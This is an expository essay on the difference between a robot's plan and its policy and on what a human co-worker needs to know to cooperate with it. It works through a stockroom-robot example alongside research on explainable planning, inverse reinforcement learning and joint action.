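# Predicting a robot's plan and understanding its policy: what a person needs in order to work with a robot

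## What a plan is, what a policy is, and what it means to explain either

In robotics, a plan is a sequence of actions that a robot intends to carry out, and a policy is the rule by which it picks an action in every situation it could meet. A robot that works near people can explain its plan by announcing its next moves, or explain its policy by conveying the rule behind those moves and the reasons for the rule. Most of the ideas come from research on automated planning, in which software works out a course of action in advance, and reinforcement learning, in which software learns a rule by trial and error, guided by a numerical score.

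A small example helps define the terms. A robot in a stockroom carries boxes, one at a time, from the shelves to a packing table. The trip takes one minute through corridor A and three minutes through corridor B, but people and trolleys sometimes block corridor A. Each time the robot has loaded a box, it chooses one of three *actions*: take A, take B, or wait at the shelves for one minute.

A *state* describes the parts of the robot's situation that affect what it does. Here those are whether corridor A is free or occupied and whether the battery is high or low, which makes only four states. The colour of the box is not part of the state, because it doesn't affect what the robot does. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011) uses a similar robot, which fetches mail and coffee in an office and tidies a laboratory. Its situation has six features (location and tidiness,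 with five possible values each, and four yes-or-no facts such as whether mail is waiting), which give 400 states.

Suppose the morning begins with corridor A free, the battery high and three boxes to move. The robot's *plan*, an ordered list of actions starting from the present state, might be ⟨take A, take A, take A⟩. The plan does not specify what the robot will do if a trolley is in the corridor when the second box is ready. "Corridor A occupied, battery high" is an *off-plan state*, one that does not occur if the plan runs as expected.

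The *policy* does contain an entry for that state, and for every other:

| Corridor A | Battery | Action |
|---|---|---|
| free | high | take A |
| free | low | take A |
| occupied | high | take B |
| occupied | low | wait |

In symbols, a policy π is a function from states to actions. For example, π(occupied, low) = wait. Some policies assign probabilities to actions instead of giving a single action, such as 0.7 to B and 0.3 to waiting. Boutilier and colleagues stress that the function has a value even for states that the robot will never enter from its starting state.

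Running the policy once produces a *trajectory*, the states and actions that actually occur. One morning's trajectory might be (free, high), take A; (occupied, high), take B; (free, low), take A; (free, low). The plan was A, A, A, but the robot took A, B, A. The same policy produced both sequences, so the robot was still following its policy when it departed from the plan.

A robot's designers build or train its policy to maximise a numerical score, called the *reward function*. Suppose the stockroom robot gains 10 points for each delivered box, loses 1 point for each minute, and loses 100 if its battery dies on the way. The morning above then scores 9 + 7 + 9 = 25. Suppose also that a blocked corridor clears in any given minute with probability 1/4. Waiting for it takes four minutes on average and the trip takes one more, so the robot loses 5 points by waiting and 3 by taking the detour.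 With a high battery, it should take the detour. With a low battery, if the battery dies on one detour in ten, the detour loses a further 10 points on average, not counting the undelivered box, so the robot should wait. The last two rows of the table follow from the score and the facts about the corridor.

A co-worker can see the corridor but not the battery, so the robot seems to go round one day and stand still the next for no reason. Time can have the same effect, because the best action can depend on how many steps remain even when the room looks the same. In one version of the office robot, Boutilier and colleagues give 3 points for having no coffee request outstanding and 1 for having no mail waiting. Delivering mail always succeeds, while delivering coffee succeeds three times in ten. When both jobs are open and the robot is empty-handed with two steps left, the best policy is to pick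 up the mail. With three steps left, it is to get the coffee (an expected 2.43 points against 2.0), because the extra step allows a second try at delivery.

### Between a plan and a policy

If a robot knows its starting state and can predict the effect of every action and every outside event, a fixed list of actions carried out without looking does as well as any scheme that reacts to what the robot finds. Boutilier and colleagues show that such a list is formally also a policy, but one that maps the step number to an action, whereas an ordinary policy maps the state to an action. The two differ in whether the robot uses what it observes along the way, which matters in a stockroom where trolleys may be moved unexpectedly.

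Planning researchers have long worked with something in between. *Planning for Contingencies*, which describes a planning program called Cassandra, calls a plan a "contingency plan" if it includes actions that the robot may or may not carry out, depending on the circumstances at the time. *Answer Set Planning* (2022) calls the same idea a "conditional plan". A conditional plan is either empty, an ordinary action followed by a conditional plan, or a sensing action, such as looking down the corridor, followed by a separate conditional plan for each thing the robot might find.

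For the stockroom robot, this could be "look down corridor A; if it is free, take A; if it is occupied, take B." That plan covers more than ⟨take A⟩ but less than the table, since it leaves out the battery and ends when the box arrives. If we added branches for the battery and every later box until the plan covered each state the robot might reach, it would pick the same actions as the policy. Planning software often searches through a space of states, so the search produces a policy more directly than an if-then program, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017).

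A co-worker may find something smaller useful, a *conditional forecast*, which states what the robot would do under each option the person is considering. For example, the robot might say, "If you leave the trolley in corridor A, I will go round by B; if you leave it by the door, I will use A." A conditional forecast has branches like a contingent plan, but the branches are the person's own options, so it doesn't cover situations the person hasn't thought of.

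People observe a robot's behaviour, not its plan or policy directly. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, a survey of work on robots whose conduct people can interpret, treat behaviour as one instance of a plan or policy, which may have loops, contingencies and abstractions that a single run does not show. They say that most of the work they survey uses "plan" to mean behaviour, and they do the same. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of actions, from behaviour, which is the trajectory of states and actions that an observer sees when the robot executes the plan.

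*Explainable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai and Nagai, 2021), by contrast, uses "plan" and "policy" interchangeably, on the ground that one can derive a plan from a policy. This is true if, as the paper assumes, the robot has a model of its surroundings. Given the present state and a forecast that the corridor stays free, the table above yields the plan A, A, A. But one can't derive the policy from that plan, because A, A, A fits a robot that goes round a blockage as well as one that waits. Using the terms interchangeably can therefore mislead readers of this literature, since a claim that people "understood the robot's plan" may mean only that they could anticipate what the robot would do in one run.

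### Coverage and depth

The contrast between explaining a plan and explaining a policy often merges two differences. Explanations differ in *coverage*, which is whether they cover the case at hand or all situations, and in *depth*, which is whether they give what the robot does or why it does it. These vary independently, so the stockroom robot could give an explanation with any of the four combinations.

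| | This case | All situations |
|---|---|---|
| **What** | "I will take the next three boxes through corridor A." | "When corridor A is free I use it. When it is occupied I go round by B if my battery is high, and wait if it is low." |
| **Why** | "I am taking B with this box because a trolley is blocking A, and going round is quicker on average than waiting." | "I lose a point for every minute and a hundred if my battery dies on the way, so I pick the option on which I expect to lose least." |

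People tend to overlook the upper right cell, which holds the whole policy but no reasons. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) formally defines this kind of explanation, a complete policy explanation, as a human-readable function that represents the action the agent takes in each state. The same work describes a shorter alternative, which explains how the policy differs from one the person already knows ("like the old robot, except that it waits when the battery is low"), but this also contains no reasons. Sakai and Nagai make the general point that presenting the policy itself does not answer a "why" question.

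Sakai and Nagai's own example belongs in the left-hand column. Someone asks a household robot for a cold fizzy drink, and it heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user might ask what it is doing (getting a drink from the pantry), how the drink will be cold (it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice), and why it chose the pantry. The answer to the last question could be that the user's younger brother drank the cold one that morning, or that the robot is leaving a cold one for later, when the user goes out. Sakai and Nagai treat these as answers to two sorts of "why", one about what led to the action ("how come?") and one about its purpose ("what for?"). Neither answer gives the robot's general rule for fetching things, so the user still wouldn't know where it goes for milk.

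Even a single plan can be explained in more than one way. *Explainable Planning* (2017) distinguishes helping people make sense of a plan, for instance by showing how its steps depend on each other in time and cause, from explaining why the planning program made its decisions. A worker can see that the box has to be loaded before it is delivered and still not know why the robot chose corridor B.

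The usual technical labels describe how much an explanation covers more than how deep it goes. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) calls an explanation local if it concerns a particular decision and global if it concerns the entire model. In planning, this can be the difference between explaining a given plan and explaining the model in general. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same terms to explanations drawn from a policy, so even a "policy explanation" can be about one case. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses "policy-level" more narrowly, to mean a summary of the agent's long-term behaviour. It puts accounts of which features drove a single action, or of how the reward shaped it, under other headings. A second survey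 with the same main title, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), lists four ways to explain a policy, including visual analysis, summaries, and policies in the form of a decision tree or an equation. A decision tree for the stockroom robot would present the same information as the table in a different form.

A *plan-level explanation* describes what the robot will do in the case at hand, which is the upper left cell. A *policy-level explanation* describes the robot's decision rule across situations, why the rule produces its behaviour, or both. It covers the other three cells, including the reason for a single detour, because that reason reveals part of the rule. A *status explanation* is more basic than any of the four. It briefly reports the current action or subtask ("loading a box") and leaves out later steps.

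### How to tell whether an explanation has worked

An explanation works by changing the person's *mental model*, which is the set of beliefs, right or wrong, that they hold about how the robot behaves and why. Researchers cannot observe these beliefs directly, so they need to test them through a task that depends on them. The right task depends on the purpose of the explanation.

We can test a plan-level explanation by asking the worker to predict the robot's next steps, such as which corridor the next box will go down, and then checking the prediction against what the robot does.

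Coverage requires the person to predict what the robot will do in a situation that the explanation did not show. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) reports a study in which participants were taught the policies of two simulated robots and then predicted the robots' actions in environments they had not seen. One robot was a taxi that had to deliver a package on a four-by-three grid. It lost one point for each action and lost points for driving through mud, and it gained points for delivering the package and for passing through recharging stations. Memorising one route would not be enough to predict the taxi's actions when the mud was in a different place.

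Depth is harder to test, because the person has to get the cause right. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati base their standard on the question "why this plan and not that one?" An explanation answers it if the person can then check, from the decision problem itself, that the alternative is no solution or is no better. Suppose a worker asks why the robot went round by B instead of waiting. She believes that corridor A always clears within a minute, so that waiting loses 2 points and the detour loses 3, which makes the detour look like the worse choice. Once she learns that the corridor clears in a given minute only one time in four, she can work out that waiting loses 5 points on average.

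Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, sort such questions on a ladder from the study of causation, whose rungs are seeing, doing and imagining. They put "What am I doing?" and "why am I going to do it?" on the middle rung, and "was it X that caused Y?" and "what if the state were different?" on the top rung. When used to test people, though, the two top-rung questions test different things, because a worker who has memorized the stockroom table can answer the one about a different state by recalling another row, without any notion of cause.

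A worker who knows only the table can't predict what the robot will do when something outside the table changes. Suppose the manager bans trolleys from stopping in corridor A, and blockages now clear with probability 3/4 each minute. Waiting now loses about 2.3 points on average, less than the detour, so once the robot's software recomputes the rule, the robot will wait even with a high battery. A worker who knows the reasons for the rule can predict this. However, someone who knows only that the robot "saves time and avoids running flat" has a true account of the cause but can't say, without the numbers, what the robot will do at a blocked corridor.

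*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) described household scenes in which a robot did something unexpected, and asked people to rate how useful they found six types of explanation. An explanation that contained only the specific action averaged 1.53, while one that gave the key facts of the context and a following action averaged 4.06. People surprised by a robot evidently want to know more than what it is doing. The ratings do not establish that the preferred explanation would have helped people predict the robot's behavior, or that they understood its cause correctly.

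To work with a robot, a person may need only the upper left cell. If the worker always knows which corridor the next box will take, she can keep out of the way and have the packing table ready, and the rest can be left to the engineer. But some of her work with the robot may depend on states that no announced plan includes, or on reasons that no forecast contains, in which case we need to know which tasks those are.

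## Why knowing the plan does not give the policy, nor the policy the plan

The stockroom robot has four states and three possible actions in each, so it could be following any of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 policies, counting only those that give a single action per state. Suppose a co-worker hears the plan ⟨take A, take A, take A⟩ and watches the robot carry it out while the corridor stays free and the battery stays high. She now knows what the robot does in one state. That excludes every policy in which the robot waits or takes B there, leaving 27. She learned this from the first trip, and the other two added nothing because the robot was in the same state each time.

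Here are three of the 27:

| Corridor A | Battery | Always waits | Always goes round | Follows the battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | high | take A | take A | take A |
| free | low | take A | take A | take B |
| occupied | high | wait | take B | wait |
| occupied | low | wait | take B | take B |

As long as the corridor is free and the battery is high, nobody could tell these robots apart. If a trolley then blocks corridor A while the battery is still high, the co-worker can identify the robot that always goes round, but the other two both wait. To tell those two apart, the co-worker would also have to see a state with a low battery. No single off-plan state separates all three robots, but any two off-plan states do.

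None of these is the robot's actual policy, which is to go round a blockage when the battery is high and wait when it is low. Even on the eventful morning described earlier, when the robot took A, B and A, it passed through only three of the four states. That leaves three policies possible, which differ in what the robot does when the corridor is blocked and the battery is low.

A robot with |A| actions and |S| states has |A|^|S| possible policies of this kind. After someone has seen its choice in k distinct states, |A|^(|S|−k) of them remain possible. The office robot of Boutilier and colleagues had 400 states. With only three actions, that gives about 7 × 10^190 policies, and about 10^143 would remain after someone had watched the robot in 100 different states.

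These figures assume that the observer knows the robot's state, but our co-worker can't see the battery. If she sees the robot take B at a blocked corridor, she can conclude only that its policy gives B for at least one of the two battery levels, which leaves 45 of the 81 policies instead of 27. If the robot may choose at random, there are infinitely many policies, and one observation rules out only those that give the observed action zero probability.

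### What people expect of a robot

One could object that nobody seriously considers all 81 policies. Even before watching the robot make a trip, the co-worker will assume that a robot built to deliver boxes uses the short corridor when it is open. This fixes two entries of the table and leaves nine policies. She will also assume that it doesn't drive into a blocked corridor, which leaves four.

The objection is right about most of the 81 policies, but four remain: wait at every blockage, go round every blockage, go round only when the battery is high, and go round only when it is low. The co-worker can't use common sense to choose between these, because each could be a reasonable way to deliver boxes. Common sense can also lead her to rule out a reasonable policy. If there is a charging point halfway along corridor B, a robot with a low battery has a good reason to go that way even when A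 is free, but she has already dismissed that policy because she didn't know about the charger.

Expectations can go further wrong when a robot has learned its policy from recorded examples. A *vision-language-action model* is a program that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested three of them (OpenVLA, pi0 and pi0.5) on altered versions of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks on which such models succeed more than 90% of the time. One task is to pick up the salad dressing and place it in a basket. When the researchers put alphabet soup where the dressing had been, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the arm grasped at the empty spot. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as it had with the original instruction.

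A person who sees the arm fetch the dressing on request will probably suppose that it would stop if the bottle were missing, since a human helper would. Many policies fit what she saw, and she infers the wrong one because she expects the arm to act like a competent helper. People can make the same mistake about combinations of tasks. One model could follow separate instructions to put a bowl on the stove and to turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for one and then the other.

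Moving the objects reduced the success rate of OpenVLA and pi0 to zero on one group of tasks, while pi0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) similarly reports that success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes to factors such as the camera angle and the robot's starting position, and that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely. The models in *LIBERO-PRO* date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may not have the same faults. But someone who has only seen such a robot succeed in familiar situations has little basis for knowing which faults it has.

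### From the policy to the reasons

Suppose the co-worker now learns the whole table. She knows what the robot does in every state, but she still can't work out why, because many different reward functions lead to the same table.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment and described the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set is always large. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain informally in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there can be several reasons for doing the same thing. The set even includes the function that gives zero points for everything, which makes every policy optimal because no action is better than any other.

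One alternative is to double every number in the stockroom score, which changes nothing about what the robot should do. The penalty for a dead battery can also vary widely. With a low battery, waiting at a blocked corridor loses 5 points on average, while the detour loses 3 points plus a tenth of the penalty. So the robot should wait whenever the penalty is above 20 (again leaving out the undelivered box). A designer who sets it at 25 gets the same table as one who sets it at 1,000, though they disagree strongly about how bad a dead battery is.

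A less obvious family of alternatives comes from *potential-based shaping*. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with the proof that one can replace a reward function R by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. Here s is the state, a the action and s′ the state that follows. The discount rate γ sets how much a point counts if it arrives one step later. The *potential* Φ assigns a number to each state, and we may choose those numbers freely, except that any state in which the task has ended must get zero.

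We can see this in the stockroom by treating the delivery of one box as the whole task and setting γ to 1. We give a potential of −4 to the two states in which corridor A is occupied, and zero to every other state. The robot then gains 4 extra points whenever it leaves one of those two states, whether the corridor clears or the robot goes round. The average points at a blocked corridor, excluding the 10 for delivering the box, are as follows.

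| Option | Original score | Shaped score |
|---|---|---|
| wait, then take A | −5 | −1 |
| take B, battery high | −3 | +1 |
| take B, battery low | −13 | −9 |

Every option has gone up by 4 points, so the detour still scores 2 points more than waiting when the battery is high and 8 points fewer when it is low. The two robots would therefore behave identically. But an accurate account of the shaped robot's reasons would include a reward for getting past blockages, which the original robot doesn't have.

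The general proof works the same way. Over a whole run, the potential of each state along the way is added when the robot arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so it cancels out. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot's choices cannot affect it. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, derives the same result step by step, showing that the value of each state shifts by its potential but the advantage of one action over another stays the same.

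Watching the robot while it is still learning may not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that instead starts with different estimates of how good each action is. Under a broad category of policies, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour.

How much a person can learn from a robot's choices depends on how the robot chooses. If it always takes the best action, its choices show which action is best but not by how much. If it sometimes picks a worse action, and does so more often when the options are close, its choices also show how close they are. In a standard model of such a robot, the odds of choosing one option over another are e^(βd), where d is how many points better the first option is and β sets how reliably the robot picks the better one. Suppose β is 1 and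 the robot is at a blocked corridor with a low battery. With a penalty of 25, waiting is better by half a point, so the robot waits about 1.6 times as often as it takes the detour. With a penalty of 100, waiting is better by 8 points, and the robot waits about 3,000 times as often. A person with a long enough record of its choices could tell these two penalties apart.

But the record would not fully determine the points. If points depend only on the state and the action, essentially only the potential remains unknown, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general kinds of states and actions, and adds that behaviour also doesn't reveal the points for anything that never happens under the robot's policy. Off-plan states are therefore a problem again,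 because if the robot never meets a situation, we learn neither what it would do there nor how it would score that situation.

Skalse and colleagues also allow the points to depend on what happens after the action, in which case behaviour reveals only the average points. Suppose one designer takes away 100 points when the battery dies, which happens on one low-battery detour in ten. Another designer takes away 10 points for every low-battery detour, whether or not the battery dies. Both robots lose an average of 10 points per low-battery detour, so they behave the same and make mistakes equally often.

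Now suppose the manager fits a better battery, which dies on only one low-battery detour in a hundred. Under the first designer's score, the detour now loses 4 points on average, which is better than waiting. Under the second designer's score it still loses 13, so that robot keeps waiting. A co-worker who had inferred the wrong score from years of accurate observation would now make wrong predictions. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits all the old behaviour can give that action any average value.

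The same example suggests that watching the robot under both batteries would partly remedy this. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that an observer can resolve the ambiguity for noisy policies by watching behaviour that comes from the same reward function in sufficiently different environments or under two different discount rates. People who work beside a single robot in the same stockroom will rarely get this chance.

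Choosing the simplest reasons that fit is not a reliable way to settle the matter, since we don't usually know how good the robot is at pursuing its score. The stockroom table fits a robot that always picks the best option under the original score. It fits equally well a robot that always picks the worst option under the same score with every sign reversed, and neither account is much simpler. According to Skalse and Abate, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that when the score and the way of choosing are learned together from behaviour alone, preferring the simplest combination always leaves some degenerate solutions that fit but are no use.

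Most of this ambiguity is harmless if we only want a second robot that behaves like the first in the same stockroom. Any reward function that makes the first robot's policy the only optimal one will work, which rules out the all-zero function but not the doubled or the shaped score. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know why the robot acts as it does, because she can't learn this by watching and will have to get it from the designers or the robot's software.

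### Knowing the policy but not the next move

Conversely, a co-worker who knows the true table by heart may still be unable to predict what the robot will do next. If a trolley is blocking corridor A, the robot's next move depends on its battery charge, which she can't see.

Most policies are also far too large to write out as a table, so people know them, if at all, as a procedure or a goal. A chess program's rule might be to search ahead for as long as the clock allows and play the move that leads to the best position found. A novice could understand this rule perfectly, and even have the program's code, without being able to predict its next move. If she could reliably work out the moves in her head, she would play as well as the program does.

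She can foresee the result. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, considers what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better chess player than another grandmaster. Yudkowsky is a weaker player than either, and can only guess the move that looks best to him, so he would predict the same move for both. His belief affects only his prediction that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city can't predict a single turn, but he can be confident that the car will reach the airport.

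Such a prediction also applies only in a particular setting. In Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but she knows it won't reach out and overturn the board.

To make the prediction about the airport, the visitor has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the city. The same kind of prediction would fail for the grasping arms in *LIBERO-PRO*, because a person who knew what the arms were supposed to do, and trusted them to do it, would have wrongly expected them to succeed after the objects had moved.

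Even when a robot succeeds at a task, its success may reveal little about how it moved. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) made small changes to the inputs of vision-language-action models in tabletop tasks and measured how long the movements took, how far the arm travelled and how jerky it was. The models could keep succeeding while their movements changed substantially, and a person working at the same table would want to know about those movements.

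People can fail at small problems too. Someone who knows how many points the office robot gets for coffee and for mail would still have to calculate that it goes for the mail when two steps are left and for the coffee when there are three.

Finally, one policy can produce many trajectories, because chance affects what follows each action. Skalse and colleagues show how a policy, together with the probabilities of what follows each action, gives a probability for every trajectory from a given starting state. Suppose that corridor A is occupied one time in five when a box is ready, independently each time, and that the battery stays high. The table then allows eight sequences of corridors for three boxes. The most likely is A, A, A, with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. For ten boxes there are 1,024 sequences, and the most likely has a probability of about 11%. So a co-worker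 who knows the policy perfectly and makes the best possible forecast of the whole morning will usually be wrong about some part of it.

The robot is subject to the same chance. It can measure its own battery, so it can tell her something that isn't in the table, such as "The battery is low, so I'm waiting for corridor A to clear." This is useful even to someone who knows the policy perfectly. But if the corridor has a 1/4 chance of clearing each minute, the robot can't predict how long it will wait. The wait will end within a minute one time in four and last more than ten minutes about one time in eighteen.

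## The argument that predicting the plan is enough for cooperation

People often cooperate just by predicting what others will do. A commuter who knows that the bus leaves at ten past eight can catch it without knowing how the company drew up the timetable or what the driver would do in a flood. Similarly, the stockroom robot's co-worker might only need to know its plan to work with it, even if she doesn't know most of its policy. The argument for this has three premises.

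1. To cooperate with the robot, she has to fit her actions to the robot's actions.
2. How well her actions fit depends only on what the robot does.
3. A correct forecast of the plan gives her what the robot will do.
4. Therefore, a correct forecast of the plan is all she needs in order to cooperate.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise. All three are true for some jobs in the stockroom.

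### Choosing the best response

Suppose the co-worker has several options, and call any one of them b. The robot will follow some trajectory τ, and U(b, τ) is how good the outcome is if she chooses b and the robot follows τ. She can't be certain of the trajectory, so she weights each one by its probability. If her choice has no effect on what the robot does, the expected value of an option is

EU(b) = Σ P(τ) U(b, τ),

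summed over all trajectories, and her best response is the option with the highest expected value.

The formula doesn't include the robot's policy or its reward function. They affect her choice only by helping to determine P(τ), so if she already knows P(τ), learning them can't change which option is best. Her best response to two robots with quite different policies is the same if P(τ) is the same for both.

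Say she has to carry some flattened cartons through corridor B, in the opposite direction to the robot. This takes her two minutes, and walking round the outside of the building takes four. If she meets the robot in the corridor, she has to back out, which adds five minutes. The robot's table has no entry for people in corridor B, so her choice doesn't affect whether it goes there. If it takes B with probability p, the corridor takes her 2 + 5p minutes on average, which is less than four as long as p is below 0.4. On a morning when the battery is high and corridor A is occupied one time in five, p is 0.2, and she should use corridor B.

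But she needs the probabilities to use the formula, not just the most likely plan. If the robot carried a wider load, meeting it might delay her by 15 minutes. Corridor B would then take her 2 + 15 × 0.2 = 5 minutes on average, so she should walk round the outside, even though the robot will probably take A. If the robot announced only "I will take A", she would wrongly choose B and lose 15 minutes one time in five, with no visible harm the rest of the time.

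She can do better still if she can look down corridor A before she sets out. The robot goes round by B exactly when A is occupied, so she can tell which way it will go. She can then use B when A is free and go outside when it isn't, which takes her 2.4 minutes on average instead of four. A robot that ignored corridor A and picked B at random one time in five would have the same probabilities for a single trip, but looking down the corridor wouldn't help her predict its route.

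To use what she sees, a person working with the robot needs the probability of each trajectory given what she sees. A defender of the argument can add this to the forecast, as in "I will take B if A is occupied," but that sentence is a row of the policy table. If a forecast gives the probability of each state and the joint probability of each state and action, she can divide the second by the first to recover the policy for every state with nonzero probability. A forecast that covers every likely surprise therefore contains much of the policy, but none of the reasons for it.

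### When her choice affects the robot

The simple formula fails if the robot reacts to her. She then has to use

EU(b) = Σ P(τ | b) U(b, τ),

where P(τ | b) is the probability that the robot would follow τ if she chose b. She needs one forecast for each option, which is a conditional forecast. A single plan supplies only one of them.

Suppose she has to restock a shelf in corridor A. If she takes her trolley in, the job takes four minutes and blocks the corridor. If she leaves the trolley by the door and carries things in by hand, the job takes seven minutes, but the robot can get past. She wants to keep their combined time low. Her minutes and the robot's are as follows:

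| | Battery high | Battery low |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley in corridor A | 4 + 3 = 7 | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| Trolley by the door | 7 + 1 = 8 | 7 + 1 = 8 |

When its battery is high, the robot goes round, which takes three minutes. When the battery is low, it waits four minutes for her to finish and then takes A. She should therefore take the trolley in when the battery is high and leave it by the door when the battery is low.

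Now suppose she has heard only the robot's plan to take A, which it made while the corridor was free. If she assumes the robot will take A whatever she does, she expects totals of five and eight minutes, so she always takes the trolley in. This is a mistake when the battery is low. The plan was a correct forecast of what the robot would do if she stayed out of the way, but she relied on it when deciding to take the trolley in.

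The robot could prevent the mistake by saying, "If you take the trolley in, I will wait until you come out. If you leave it by the door, I will use corridor A." She can then choose correctly without knowing that the robot has a battery. For a single decision between known options, a conditional forecast is therefore as useful as knowing the whole policy.

Once there are enough decisions, the policy is shorter to explain than a forecast for every sequence of choices. If she chooses where to leave the trolley before each of ten boxes, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and she would need a forecast for each. The policy table has four rows, and anyone who knows it and can see the battery gauge can work out any of those forecasts.

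### Acting side by side and acting together

Philosophers who study joint action have mostly rejected the idea that responding well to other people's behaviour amounts to acting together with them. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two companions walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks beside them at about the same pace, without anyone colliding. Each of the three may be doing what is best for them given what the others are doing, and all three may know this. That description fits the stranger as well as the companions, so it leaves out whatever makes two of them companions.

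Bratman proposes seven conditions that would jointly be enough for acting together. Each companion intends that they both walk, and intends this to come about through both their intentions rather than by dragging the other along. Each intends that their more detailed plans will *mesh*, meaning that both can be carried out. Each is willing to give the other some help. Each will keep the intention only while the other does, and they adjust to each other in ways that serve the shared walk. All of this is common knowledge between them.

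Most of these conditions concern what a partner would do if things went differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who intend to paint a house together but don't yet share an intention, because one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. It wouldn't be enough for both to pick green by luck if neither was disposed to adjust when their plans conflicted. An observer who could perfectly forecast that two people would paint a house green still couldn't tell whether they would adjust to each other if, for example, the green paint ran out.

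The same source describes an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which people scattered across a park run to a shelter. They may be picnickers caught in the rain or dancers performing a piece. Their movements could be identical either way, so here too a forecast of the movements doesn't distinguish picnickers from dancers.

This counts against the first premise if cooperation means what Bratman means by acting together, but a co-worker may want much less from a robot than companionship. The psychologists Sebanz, Bekkering and Knoblich (2006) use a broader working definition in *Joint action*. It covers any social interaction in which two or more individuals coordinate in space and time to change their surroundings, so getting boxes to a packing table would qualify. The philosophical article *Cooperation* also denies that people need to share intentions to cooperate, and adds that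 people who share them may still fail to cooperate.

Bratman's own theory supports the argument in that it doesn't require people who act together to have the same reasons. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022), he allows two people who travel to Boston together to have different reasons for going. If people can act together in his demanding sense without sharing reasons, a stockroom worker probably doesn't need to share, or even know, all of the robot's reasons to work with it.

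### The least that partners need to know

Some psychologists think cooperation can require even less than predicting the partner's plan. In *A minimal architecture for joint action*, Vesper, Butterfill and colleagues (2010) argue that to act jointly, a person need only have in mind her own task, the goal, and the fact that her task alone won't achieve it. They abbreviate this as "ME + X", where X may be another person or some other force. Two people lifting a picnic basket by its two handles can each raise a handle without thinking about the other's task.

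Vesper and colleagues discuss an experiment in which chimpanzees could reach food only if two of them pulled the ends of a rope at about the same time. The chimpanzees succeeded, but Vesper and colleagues point out that a chimpanzee might have done this without any idea of its partner's task, by waiting until the partner began to pull and the rope went tight. The experiment doesn't establish that the chimpanzees worked this way, and the method depends on the rope, which signals at every moment whether the partner is pulling. A worker waiting at a packing table has no such signal from a robot two corridors away.

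Vesper and colleagues say that knowing a partner's task is usually very useful, even when it isn't necessary. They limit their claim to immediate actions and leave joint work that involves long-term planning to theories about language and intention. Van der Wel, Sebanz and Knoblich (2016), in *A joint action perspective on embodiment*, describe the minimal view as saving mental effort, since each partner tracks only the parts of the other's contribution that coordination requires. On this view, how much a person needs to know about a robot depends on how closely their work is connected.

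When people do keep track of a partner's task, they often know it as a conditional rule. Sebanz and colleagues define knowing someone's task as knowing the conditions under which that person will perform a certain action. For example, a pedestrian expects cars to stop when their light is red. This rule covers more than a plan, because it includes what drivers will do if the light turns red, but less than a policy, because it leaves out everything else they might do. It also lets the pedestrian predict further ahead than watching the cars would, since the pedestrian can prepare for a red light before it comes.

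People seem to pick up such rules even when they have no use for them. In one experiment that Sebanz and colleagues review, two people sat side by side looking at pictures of a hand with a coloured ring. One responded only to red rings and the other only to green. When it was the partner's turn to respond, recordings of brain activity showed a stronger sign that the person was holding back a response than when the person did the same task alone. Sebanz and colleagues infer that each person knew what the partner should do and had to suppress the same action in themselves. The partners were human and the rule was very simple, so the finding may not apply to a robot whose rule depends on a hidden battery.

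### Finding a better plan together

The best-response formula gives only the person's best action for a fixed robot behaviour. Even a perfect response to the robot's plan can lead to a much worse result than the best combination of human and robot plans.

Suppose an order consists of three boxes, and the heavy one has to go at the bottom of the carton. The robot plans to bring the heavy box last, which saves it a minute. Once the co-worker knows this, the best she can do is leave the carton empty until the heavy box arrives, and she loses five minutes. If the robot brought the heavy box first, it would lose one minute and she would lose none. To get this improvement, she has to know whether the robot would change its plan if she asked, not just predict its current plan more accurately. Predicting how the robot would respond to a request is another conditional forecast, with asking as one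 of her options.

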